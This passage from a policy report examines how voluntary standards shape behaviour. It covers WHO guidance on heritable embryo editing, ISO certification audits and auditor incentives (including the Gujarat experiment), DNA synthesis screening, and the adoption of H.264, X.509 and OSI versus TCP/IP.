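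Fear of disgrace or punishment probably also matters. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, republished an article by a Boston reporter who had heard from scientists who privately favoured editing embryos. Most were too timid to say so in public, and the reporter thought they had He Jiankui's imprisonment in mind. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some scientists stay silent because they fear the consequences, not because they agree with WHO.

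It is hard to credit WHO with much of the restraint, because its statement repeated a position scientists had taken in 2015 and the strongest prohibitions came from governments. Better evidence of WHO's influence would be a scientist or company that could legally proceed in some country but waited, citing WHO's position as the reason.

### Embryo research and start-ups in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have meanwhile become better at editing embryos. In June 2026 a team led by the geneticist Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing two places in the genome of single-cell human embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the work. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to find out whether this would avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier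 experiments. It did not implant the embryos.

Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, said that Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists, and called the study a gateway to enhancement. But the experiment did not violate WHO's statement, which concerns clinical use. American law does not forbid such research either, if it is done without federal money. The company Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos, supported the work, so a refusal by public funders would not have stopped it.

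Other companies want to go further. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced what NPR called the first company with public plans to create gene-edited babies. She told NPR that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company became Manhattan Genomics and recruited several well-known reproductive scientists. Undark (2026) reports that it closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict". She launched Origin Genomics in New York the same month, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The title refers to Tie's former marriage to He Jiankui.

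Origin Genomics said at its launch that it was "solely focused on research" into severe inherited diseases. It promised to work only in the United States, comply with federal and state regulations, and advance only once it had met safety thresholds. It also promised oversight by an independent ethics board, though an ethics committee had already failed to stop He Jiankui. The launch statement did not mention WHO and left open who would set the safety thresholds. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was testing its technology in cells and aimed to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

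Preventive, another American start-up, also says it is still doing preclinical research. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, speaks of "responsible advancement". But the company has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where rules may be looser. WHO's statement applies to "anyone", including companies in the Emirates, so Preventive's search suggests that it feels constrained by American law but not by the statement.

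### A moratorium, a treaty or a professional consensus

Critics want something firmer than guidance. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”*, written after a third international summit in 2023, objects that the safeguards are not legally binding, depend on scientists' good faith and have no international convention behind them. Borham and colleagues add that nobody independently audits compliance and that many countries lack clear criminal penalties. He Jiankui's experiment supports this view, since he ignored a well-publicised consensus.

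The best-known call for a moratorium, which Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others published in *Nature* in 2019, was more modest. They proposed that governments voluntarily commit not to approve heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself under certain conditions. They did not want to stop laboratory research or the treatment of patients. Their moratorium would also have been soft law, but named governments would have committed to it and it would have had a set date for review.

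*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) argues against a moratorium, a treaty and early national legislation. A moratorium must specify what it forbids and when it ends, and governments disagree about both. Researchers could move to countries that had not joined, while those who stayed might abandon useful work because of extra paperwork or public suspicion. A treaty would take years to negotiate and could be out of date before it took effect. The United Nations tried to reach an agreement on human cloning but produced only a declaration, which many countries refused to support. National laws can be passed sooner, but they are hard to amend once religious and political groups have taken sides.

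They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus", which scientists, clinicians and others in the field would revise as evidence came in. Journals, funders, universities, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics would enforce it by withholding what they control. Law would follow once the consensus was mature. They model it partly on ICH's rules on clinical trials. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* agrees that soft law is quicker than a treaty and copes better with scientific uncertainty, but notes that it depends on countries and institutions to implement it.

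The proposal is weaker than ICH's guidelines, which have force because drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market. A privately funded start-up does not need a public grant or a paper in a leading journal, and biotechnology companies and fertility clinics are poor gatekeepers if they expect to profit from the procedure. Consensus among scientists can also fade. Many Western scientists condemned Huang's experiment in 2015, yet within five years researchers had published more than ten papers on similar work. Kaan and colleagues could reasonably say that scientists were learning from evidence, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they were instead getting used to something they once opposed.

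Kaan and colleagues make a stronger case that law is rigid. Origin Genomics also wants to offer mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid a different group of inherited diseases. Britain and Australia permit it, but the company says it would need new legislation to offer it in the United States. The American clause on heritable editing also stops the FDA from assessing companies' evidence, which gives them another reason to look for a more permissive country. A ban with an expiry date would be less rigid, but somebody would then have to decide whether heritable editing had become safe enough. WHO excluded that question from its committee's remit.

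## ISO management standards and certification by auditors

Like WHO's framework on embryo editing, ISO's best-known standards leave others to decide what level of performance to require, but they come with outside audits, which the framework lacks. A firm can hire an auditor to confirm that it follows ISO 9001, on quality management, or ISO 14001, on environmental management, and show customers the certificate. How much customers can learn from it depends on what the auditor examines and who pays for the audit.

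### What the standards require

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are management system standards. They cover how an organisation sets goals, assigns duties and checks itself, but do not set a performance level for its products. A factory that makes chairs to last two years can meet ISO 9001 as fully as one that makes chairs to last fifty, as long as each reliably delivers what it promised.

Under ISO 9001, a firm decides which parts of its business the system covers, writes a quality policy and sets measurable objectives. It works out what its customers and the law require of the product and plans how to meet those requirements. It keeps records showing, for example, that it inspected goods, calibrated instruments and trained staff. When something goes wrong, the firm has to record the fault, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked. It also audits itself at planned intervals, and senior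 managers review the results.

ISO 14001 applies the same cycle to environmental harm. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) explains that a firm first comprehensively reviews its environmental practices, then draws up an action plan, assigns responsibilities and plans how to correct problems. A dye works might list everything it discharges into the river, identify the permits that apply and set a target of using 10% less water. A firm must commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has the same basic structure.

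### Audits and accreditation

A firm may declare that it meets either standard, but a buyer has little reason to take its word. Most firms that want credit for following one therefore choose and pay a certification body, usually a private company, to audit them. The auditor first checks the firm's documents, then visits to see whether staff work as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year and fully reassesses the firm before the certificate expires.

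Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certification bodies. Many countries have a single national one. They use an ISO standard for certification bodies to assess whether each one is competent and impartial, and they watch some of its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's decisions, so a German buyer can rely on a certificate from an accredited certification body in Brazil. Certification bodies pay for their accreditation, just as firms pay for their certification.

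Auditors classify failures as minor or major. A missing training record would usually be minor, while having no working system for handling complaints would be major. A new applicant gets no certificate until it has corrected the major failures. A certified firm gets a deadline to correct them, and if it misses the deadline, the certification body can suspend and eventually withdraw its certificate.

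Nobody fines a firm that loses its certificate or stops it from producing, and the firm can apply to a different certification body. The loss therefore hurts the firm only as much as its customers, or others whose opinion matters to it, care about the certificate. Potoski and Prakash give the lack of sanctions as one reason to doubt that ISO 14001 would work. They also point out that any firm may join, even one with a poor legal record.

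### Certificate numbers

At the end of 2024 there were 1,474,118 valid ISO 9001 certificates and 676,232 for ISO 14001, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count. One certificate can cover several workplaces, and the ISO 9001 certificates covered about 2.3 million. The count includes only certificates from accredited bodies, according to *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies.

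These totals are a poor guide to growth. The ISO 9001 figure was 916,842 in 2020 and 837,978 in 2023, so the 2024 total implies a rise of 76% in one year. It is very unlikely that 636,000 more organisations passed an audit in that time. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) gives a better explanation for such swings: some certification bodies report their figures one year and not the next.

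Even an exact count would measure only uptake, because a factory that prepared its files the week before the audit counts the same as one that reorganised its work.

### Why firms pay for certification

Certification is expensive enough that firms need a reason to seek it. Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate from 2000 that setting up an environmental management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large sites spent about $1 million. Managers at three certified plants all complained about the paperwork.

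The most direct reason for companies to get certified is that large buyers require it. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. Certificates also help exporters, whose foreign customers cannot easily visit the factory. Governments can add to the pressure by asking for certificates when they award contracts. Finadium's *FHI*, a summary of a report on AI standards from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, lists government purchasing among the ways voluntary standards spread.

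Other firms want to signal good management to people who cannot see inside the plant. A company could adopt every practice in ISO 14001 without telling anyone and keep any savings on energy or raw materials, but neighbours, investors and officials could not easily tell it apart from a careless competitor. Potoski and Prakash compare the standard to a club whose members pay for the right to use its good name. Some farms in Iowa formed a certified cooperative, hoping to attract investment in biotechnology research.

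The intended audience for certification is often the government. All nine American environmental regulators interviewed by Potoski and Prakash thought that certification showed some commitment, although one said that very few of them would give certified plants "an auto pass". Plants were more likely to get certified if they had received more inspections or were in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollution. *Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes Sancho, 2011) found that early adoption of ISO 14001 was also more likely in countries where the government was strongly committed to protecting the environment. The demand for a private, voluntary certificate thus seems to come partly from public regulation.

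### ISO 14001 and American factories

Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American plants subject to clean air rules, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. For each plant they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance.

The study used a two-stage model because certified plants might have differed from the others to begin with. The first stage estimated how likely each plant was to become certified, based on its size, emissions, inspections and legal record in 1995 and 1996, its neighbourhood, and its state's policies. The second stage estimated the effect of certification on compliance, adjusting for the plant's earlier record and for unobserved traits that might affect both certification and compliance. For instance, a plant with an unusually diligent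 manager might be more likely to become certified and less likely to break the rules.

In the model, certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash describe as about 25 days a year. The estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 14 points.

The unadjusted difference between the groups was much smaller. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the model's adjustments. These adjustments imply that the plants that joined would otherwise have broken the rules more often than average, whereas the usual worry is that the best firms volunteer first.

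The data provide some support for this. Plants that had been out of compliance about half the time had a predicted 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for plants that had always or never complied. Plants with a mixed record may have the most to gain from a better reputation. But the result depends heavily on the correction, so it is only as reliable as the correction's assumptions.

One of these assumptions, that a plant's earlier emissions affect whether it joins but do not directly affect whether it complies, is doubtful. The researchers used it to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. They argued that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than amounts of pollution, but a plant that emits more probably has more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to break. They report that the result does not depend on this assumption,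 but without it the correction relies on another assumption, about the statistical distribution of the unobserved traits.

The timing is also imprecise, because a plant certified late in 2001 counts as certified even though the researchers measured its compliance mostly before then. Its compliance in some of those earlier months may reflect preparation for the audit, and in others it may be unrelated.

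Potoski and Prakash examined emissions separately in *Covenants with weak swords*, because a plant can obey air rules without polluting less. They found that among more than 3,000 American plants, those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, despite which it apparently had some effect.

Responsible Care, an older scheme run by the American chemical industry's trade association, also asks members to adopt an environmental management system. Potoski and Prakash cite research that found no sign that it had reduced members' pollution. They suggest that outside audits might explain why ISO 14001 did better, since an auditor makes it harder for a firm to join and then do nothing. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two schemes differ in other ways.

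All the plants in Potoski and Prakash's study of ISO 14001 faced binding air rules and government inspectors, and they do not claim that the standard would have worked under weaker law. A management system can help a plant find out which rules it is breaking, but this is much less useful where no rules exist or nobody enforces them.

### Certified firms that change little

Later research on individual facilities found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified ones. Certified facilities that followed ISO 14001 thoroughly did better than uncertified ones, but those that followed it poorly did not. This finding fits the idea that some certified facilities comply only on paper. It is weaker evidence that the standard itself improved performance, because a well-run plant may both follow the standard thoroughly and pollute less for other reasons.

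*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply. Their choice depended partly on their own abilities, but also on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and whether they expected customers to punish failures. Auditors had certified all these firms, so the audits alone did not ensure full compliance. A customer that also visits the factory will probably get fuller compliance than one that asks only to see the certificate.

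The evidence for other outcomes is more favourable. Data on 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 link ISO 14001 to higher profits and to lower carbon emissions for a given amount of business, although a company's total emissions can still rise if its business grows. The reduction was greater for companies in countries where the public cared less about the environment, perhaps because companies elsewhere were already under pressure to cut emissions.

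### ISO 9001 and workers

ISO 9001 might affect workers as well as customers. Written procedures could make a workplace safer or make jobs more repetitive. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined these effects using data on nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not.

Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those that did not. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. These results showed little sign that ISO 9001 harmed workers.

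Matching is a reasonable way to account for better firms volunteering first, but it only removes differences that appear in the records. A manager who expects the business to grow has more reason to pay for certification than one who expects it to close, and no database records those expectations. This could explain part of the large difference in survival. Faster sales growth is also ambiguous evidence about quality, because if buyers insist on a certificate, a company can win orders by obtaining one even if its products stay the same.

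### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

The firm chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. Suppose an auditing company makes a profit of $4,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $20,000. If it reports a serious failure, there is a 50% chance that the factory will switch to another auditor, so reporting the failure costs the auditor $10,000 on average.

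If the auditor hides the failure, it risks losing its accreditation, which is worth $200,000 to it. With a 2% chance of being caught, the expected cost of hiding the failure is $4,000, which is less than the $10,000 the auditor would lose if the factory replaced it for reporting the failure. Reporting becomes the better choice if the chance of being caught exceeds 5%, or if the factory cannot replace its auditor.

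Real auditors have other motives, including professional pride. Buyers might also stop trusting certificates from an auditing company known for leniency. But most buyers never learn how an audit went, and a factory that wants an easy audit may prefer a company with that reputation.

#### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. These were not ISO audits, but the plants chose and paid their auditors, as firms do under ISO 14001. Duflo and colleagues mention ISO 14001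 as a system with the same conflict of interest.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants in Gujarat all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system's formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

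The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
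- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same technical staff to a sample of these plants too, which let them compare what auditors reported with the pollution the plants released.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports greatly understated pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

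The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since the particle levels that auditors reported still clustered below the limit more than the repeat measurements did. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

The plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings,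 the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

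The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were introduced together. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution just when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, if a central fund paid the auditor but the plant could still choose the auditor, the plant would choose a lenient one.

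#### How far the result applies to ISO certificates

The experiment shows that an auditor's findings can depend on who hires the auditor, and that better audits can change what firms do. It cannot show how many ISO certificates are undeserved. ISO auditors work under accreditation bodies that may supervise them better than Gujarat's regulator did, and some buyers inspect their suppliers themselves.

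In other ways ISO audits are harder to police than the Gujarat audits, where a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. An ISO auditor judges whether a management system is adequate. Two honest auditors might disagree about that, so it would be difficult to prove that a lenient judgement was dishonest.

The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. An honest ISO audit has consequences only if a buyer or regulator responds to it. Separating auditors from the firms they audit would make certificates more reliable, but somebody would have to organise it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives in this way.

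### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

ISO has also written a standard for DNA synthesis, a newer technology that could be catastrophically misused. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, who use it for work such as developing medicines and vaccines, but a customer might also order DNA from a dangerous virus. ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, covers suppliers of synthetic genes and longer stretches of DNA. Much of it concerns quality, such as whether the DNA matches the sequence ordered. Under the standard, suppliers should also screen orders, which generally means checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

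The standard probably changed little at the leading suppliers. Several of them had already founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen orders and customers. The American government published voluntary guidance on screening the following year. Suppliers that do not screen have a financial reason not to start, because screening takes staff time and can delay orders.

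Ordinary buyers give these suppliers little reason to change. A car maker that asks for ISO 9001 expects better parts, but a laboratory gains nothing from its supplier's checks on other customers, which benefit the public instead. Finadium's summary similarly argues that, in AI, market forces are too weak to spread standards for basic research and other work that is far from producing anything to sell.

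Public funders can supply the missing demand. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Suppliers would have had to screen to sell to this large group of customers, but they would not have needed an ISO certificate, because they could state that they met the framework's own criteria. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

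## ITU standards for telecommunications and the internet

Firms usually pay for an ISO 9001 certificate because a customer or regulator may ask to see it. The ITU's standards are voluntary, apart from its radio rules, and many have spread without that kind of pressure. Almost every phone can play video in an ITU format, and secure websites use another to prove their identity. Both standards make products work together, so a firm that ignores them loses customers.

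### Why compatibility standards spread and safety standards often don't

Suppose two firms, A and B, make video phones and each has to choose a format, X or Y. If they choose the same one, their customers can call each other and both firms sell more phones. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
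| A chooses Y | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |

If firm A expects firm B to choose standard X, A earns 10 by choosing X and only 2 by choosing Y. B is in the same position. A standard-setting body can therefore get both firms to use X by publishing it, without anyone inspecting them, provided each believes the other will follow.

But if both firms already use Y, neither will switch to X alone, because its profit would fall from 8 to 2. They could stay with Y indefinitely, although both would earn more with X. An official standard that arrives late can therefore lose to a worse one already in use.

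Suppose two firms must each decide whether to run a safety test that costs $6 million. Each test prevents accidents that would scare customers away from the whole industry, so it is worth $4 million to each firm, whether or not that firm paid for it. If neither firm runs the test, each earns $10 million.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 12, 12 | 8, 14 |
| A skips the test | 14, 8 | 10, 10 |

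A and B each earn $2 million more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn $10 million each, when they could have earned $12 million each by both testing. Publishing a standard that recommends the test does not change these payoffs, but a regulator or large buyer can change them by making a firm lose more than $2 million if it skips the test.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, also distinguish coordination problems from this second kind, known as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the two typically lead to different mixtures of public and private governance. Some technologies, such as secure websites, involve both problems.

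### H.264 and online video

Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second needs about 1.5 gigabits per second. H.264 can reduce this to a few megabits per second. An encoder, the software that compresses the video, divides each frame into small blocks. It predicts each block from a similar patch in a frame it has already processed, or from neighbouring blocks. It then stores only the instructions for making the prediction and the difference between the prediction and the actual block, discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. H.264 specifies how a player must turn the compressed data back into pictures, but leaves companies free to compete on how well their encoders compress.

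In early 1998, the ITU called for proposals for a video coding standard, aiming to halve the data needed for a given picture quality. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, had their own video group, MPEG. According to the Eduard Rhein Stiftung's *Contributions to video coding and to the development of the H.264/AVC standard*, the ITU's draft won a comparison test that MPEG ran. The two groups formed a joint team in December 2001 and approved a common text in 2003. ITU's *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (2026) lists 16 editions, the latest from June 2026.

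In the mid-2010s, the ITU said H.264 accounted for over 80% of internet video and roughly half of all traffic on the world's communication networks. The ITU was describing its own success, but a later industry survey also points to very wide use. Streaming Media Blog's *New Codec Data* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents used H.264, more than twenty years after its approval.

Companies would have needed a common video format even without the ITU, and might have settled on one owned by a single firm. The official bodies probably contributed most by merging their projects, since two rival official formats could have left phone makers and video sites waiting to see which would win.

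H.264 is not free because many companies own patents on the methods it uses. The ITU asks patent owners to declare whether they will license their patents on reasonable terms, but it does not set the price. Owners often combine their patents in a pool, which sells one licence for all of them. The first H.264 pool charged a royalty for each product, up to a yearly limit. A second pool appeared in 2004. CableLabs (2016), the American cable industry's research organisation, describes the confusion over whether companies needed both licences.

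The fees did not stop H.264 from spreading, partly because the pool kept them low for online video. In August 2010, soon after Google released a rival format, VP8, as open-source software, the pool announced that it would not charge royalties for video that was free to viewers. Large subscription services paid at most $100,000 a year. Streaming Media's *H.264 Streaming Fees* reports that since the start of 2026 the list price for the largest services has been $4.5 million, although companies that already had a licence keep their old terms. Many of the patents have expired, but the fee does not automatically fall as they do. A service that depends on H.264 cannot easily avoid paying, because its viewers' devices already use the format.

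### X.509 and secure websites

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file containing the site's name, a start and end date, and a public key, which anyone can use to check messages signed with the site's matching secret key. The organisation that issued the certificate, called a certification authority, has signed it. The browser checks that the signature comes from an authority on its list of trusted authorities, that the name matches the site, and that the certificate is in date. It then makes the site prove that it holds the secret key. X.509 defines the layout of the certificate, so any browser can read certificates from any issuer.

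X.509 began in 1988 as part of X.500, a set of standards for electronic directories of people and organisations. Engineers trying to use its certificates for secure email in the early 1990s found that the format lacked fields they needed. The ITU and ISO finished a third version in 1996 that let any organisation add fields. This made X.509 more useful but left so many options that two products could both follow it and still not work together.

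The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers who write the internet's technical standards, therefore wrote a narrower version of X.509. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) gives rules for using X.509 on the internet that do not assume an X.500 directory exists. In 2000 the ITU changed the title of X.509 because so many applications had nothing to do with directories, the format's original purpose (Lemaire, *History of X.509*).

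Patents have mattered less for X.509 than for H.264. RSA, the signature method in most early web certificates, was patented in the United States until 2000, but X.509 also works with other signature methods. *Information technology* (2019), ITU's record of the standard's latest edition, lists patent statements, yet websites can now get certificates for free.

A common format was not enough to get most websites to use it. In 2015, 27 years after the first edition, only about 30% to 45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, the secure connection that relies on these certificates. The share reached 95% to 99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Adoption had been closer to the safety game than to the compatibility game, because site owners had to buy and install the certificates, while much of the benefit went to visitors.

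Two things changed the owners' incentives during those years. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, started issuing free certificates in 2015. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites, but does not claim all the credit for the growth of encryption. Browser makers also began to label sites without HTTPS as "not secure". Google planned to have Chrome ask users' permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026. Free certificates and browser warnings arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the growth of encryption.

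Browser makers also enforce security rules on the certification authorities. They meet the authorities in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group that sets requirements for web certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records a vote to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, so that fewer certificates contain outdated information. Twenty-five authorities voted in favour, five abstained, and all four voting browser makers supported it. An authority that breaks the rules risks removal from browsers' lists, after which visitors to its customers' sites would see warnings. The ITU wrote the certificate format but has no comparable power over the companies that issue certificates.

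### Open Systems Interconnection and TCP/IP

The ITU and ISO had much less success with a larger project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which was supposed to let computers everywhere exchange data. Governments supported OSI, and some required it in their own purchases, but the internet's TCP/IP replaced it.

#### How the two projects developed

Packet switching breaks a message into pieces and reassembles them at the other end. In the early 1970s, the engineers working on it disagreed about how the pieces should travel. Many computer scientists favoured datagrams, which the network routes separately, like letters in the post. Telephone companies preferred virtual circuits, in which the network first sets up a connection, as for a phone call.

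In 1975, an international group of researchers submitted a datagram design to the CCITT, the ITU committee that later became its standards division. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested, according to Andrew Russell's history *OSI* in IEEE Spectrum. The following year they published X.25, a standard for virtual circuits. Vint Cerf, one of the disappointed researchers, joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. There he and Robert Kahn directed a small group of contractors working on the internet's protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data.

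Other researchers turned to ISO, which started the OSI project in 1977 after a British proposal. They wanted customers to be able to connect machines from any maker instead of depending on IBM or a national telephone monopoly. General Motors, for example, had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible equipment. OSI split the work of a network into seven layers, from physical cables up to applications such as email, so different committees could work on different layers.

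ISO's committee then formed an alliance with the CCITT, and the argument about datagrams and virtual circuits resumed. The two sides never settled it, so they put both options into OSI, which made it larger and more complicated. They published the overall model in 1984, and standards for individual tasks followed.

By then IBM, Honeywell and Digital Equipment had invested heavily in OSI, and European governments backed it. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, recalls that most European governments and the European Commission would not fund internet research. In 1983, the Defense Department and the US standards agency asked the National Research Council to compare the internet's method of moving data with OSI's. The council's 1985 report recommended a move to the OSI protocol, and the Defense Department officially agreed, although it had funded TCP/IP. ETHW, a website on the history of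 engineering, calls the report a decisive contribution to the global consensus in favour of OSI.

The US government also wrote OSI into its purchasing rules through a document called GOSIP. In it, NIST, the renamed standards agency, stated that federal agencies "shall" use GOSIP when buying network products. *GOSIP Overview* says the rule was adopted in February 1989, enforced from August 1990, and compulsory for new purchases and major upgrades. The government went well beyond endorsing OSI by making it a condition for companies that wanted its business.

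But there were fewer OSI products to buy, as NIST acknowledged when it set up a panel to reconsider the policy. In 1994, NIST reported, the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs and recommended that agencies consider technical merit and the market as well as a protocol's official status. A later NIST buyers' guide confirms that the government had dropped the requirement to buy OSI. By the mid-1990s, TCP/IP was the usual choice for computer networks worldwide.

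#### Why OSI lost

Russell puts much of the blame on the committees. Any interested party could take part, including companies with a reason to delay, and IBM's representatives skilfully steered the work towards IBM's interests. Delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In 1989, the OSI supporter Brian Carpenter received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

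Committees cannot fully explain OSI's failure, because the successful H.264 standard also came from one. X.509 came from OSI itself, and its full title still includes "Open Systems Interconnection". Internet engineers could use X.509's certificate format without building the rest of OSI, whereas a working OSI network needed many standards to fit together.

Landweber, who helped build an early American academic network, emphasises working code. Internet engineers wrote prototypes, tested whether they worked together, and changed the design. He says that some OSI standards were never fully implemented. He was on the winning side and is hardly neutral, but the history of X.509 supports him, since engineers found the gaps in the 1988 format only when they tried to use it. OSI did have some working code, however, because companies sold OSI products.

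Price also mattered. Companies could implement TCP/IP without paying anyone, but had to buy OSI standards from ISO one paper copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, described the choice as between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive. The documents were presumably a small part of the cost of developing a network product, so the free, ready-made software was probably the bigger attraction. H.264 spread despite its royalties, but it had no equally established free competitor when it appeared.

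The US government had paid for much of that software by subsidising researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Landweber credits steady support from ARPA's successor, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation throughout the 1980s. But money alone cannot explain the result, since he estimates that other countries wasted billions of dollars on the competition. American funding did more good partly because it produced software that people could use immediately.

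On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. The network was small enough for ARPA to switch everyone at once. This helped TCP/IP gain an early lead. In *OSI* (2013), a reply to Russell's article, the internet engineer Noel Chiappa argues that this head start was "a really Big Deal", because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. OSI was then in the same position as format X in the first table when both firms already use Y.

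Scholars still disagree about how much of TCP/IP's success came from this lead and how much from its quality. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards*, examine whether TCP/IP won because earlier choices had locked users in or because users judged it better technically and economically. Jakobs, in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*, argues that the failure of OSI's email system is explained neither by the usual theories of standards battles nor by two popular accounts of the internet's victory. The effects of the lead and of quality are hard to separate because each reinforced the other. Free software brought in users, and their experience exposed faults that engineers could fix. Each year of delay left OSI with more users to win over.

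### The facial recognition proposals

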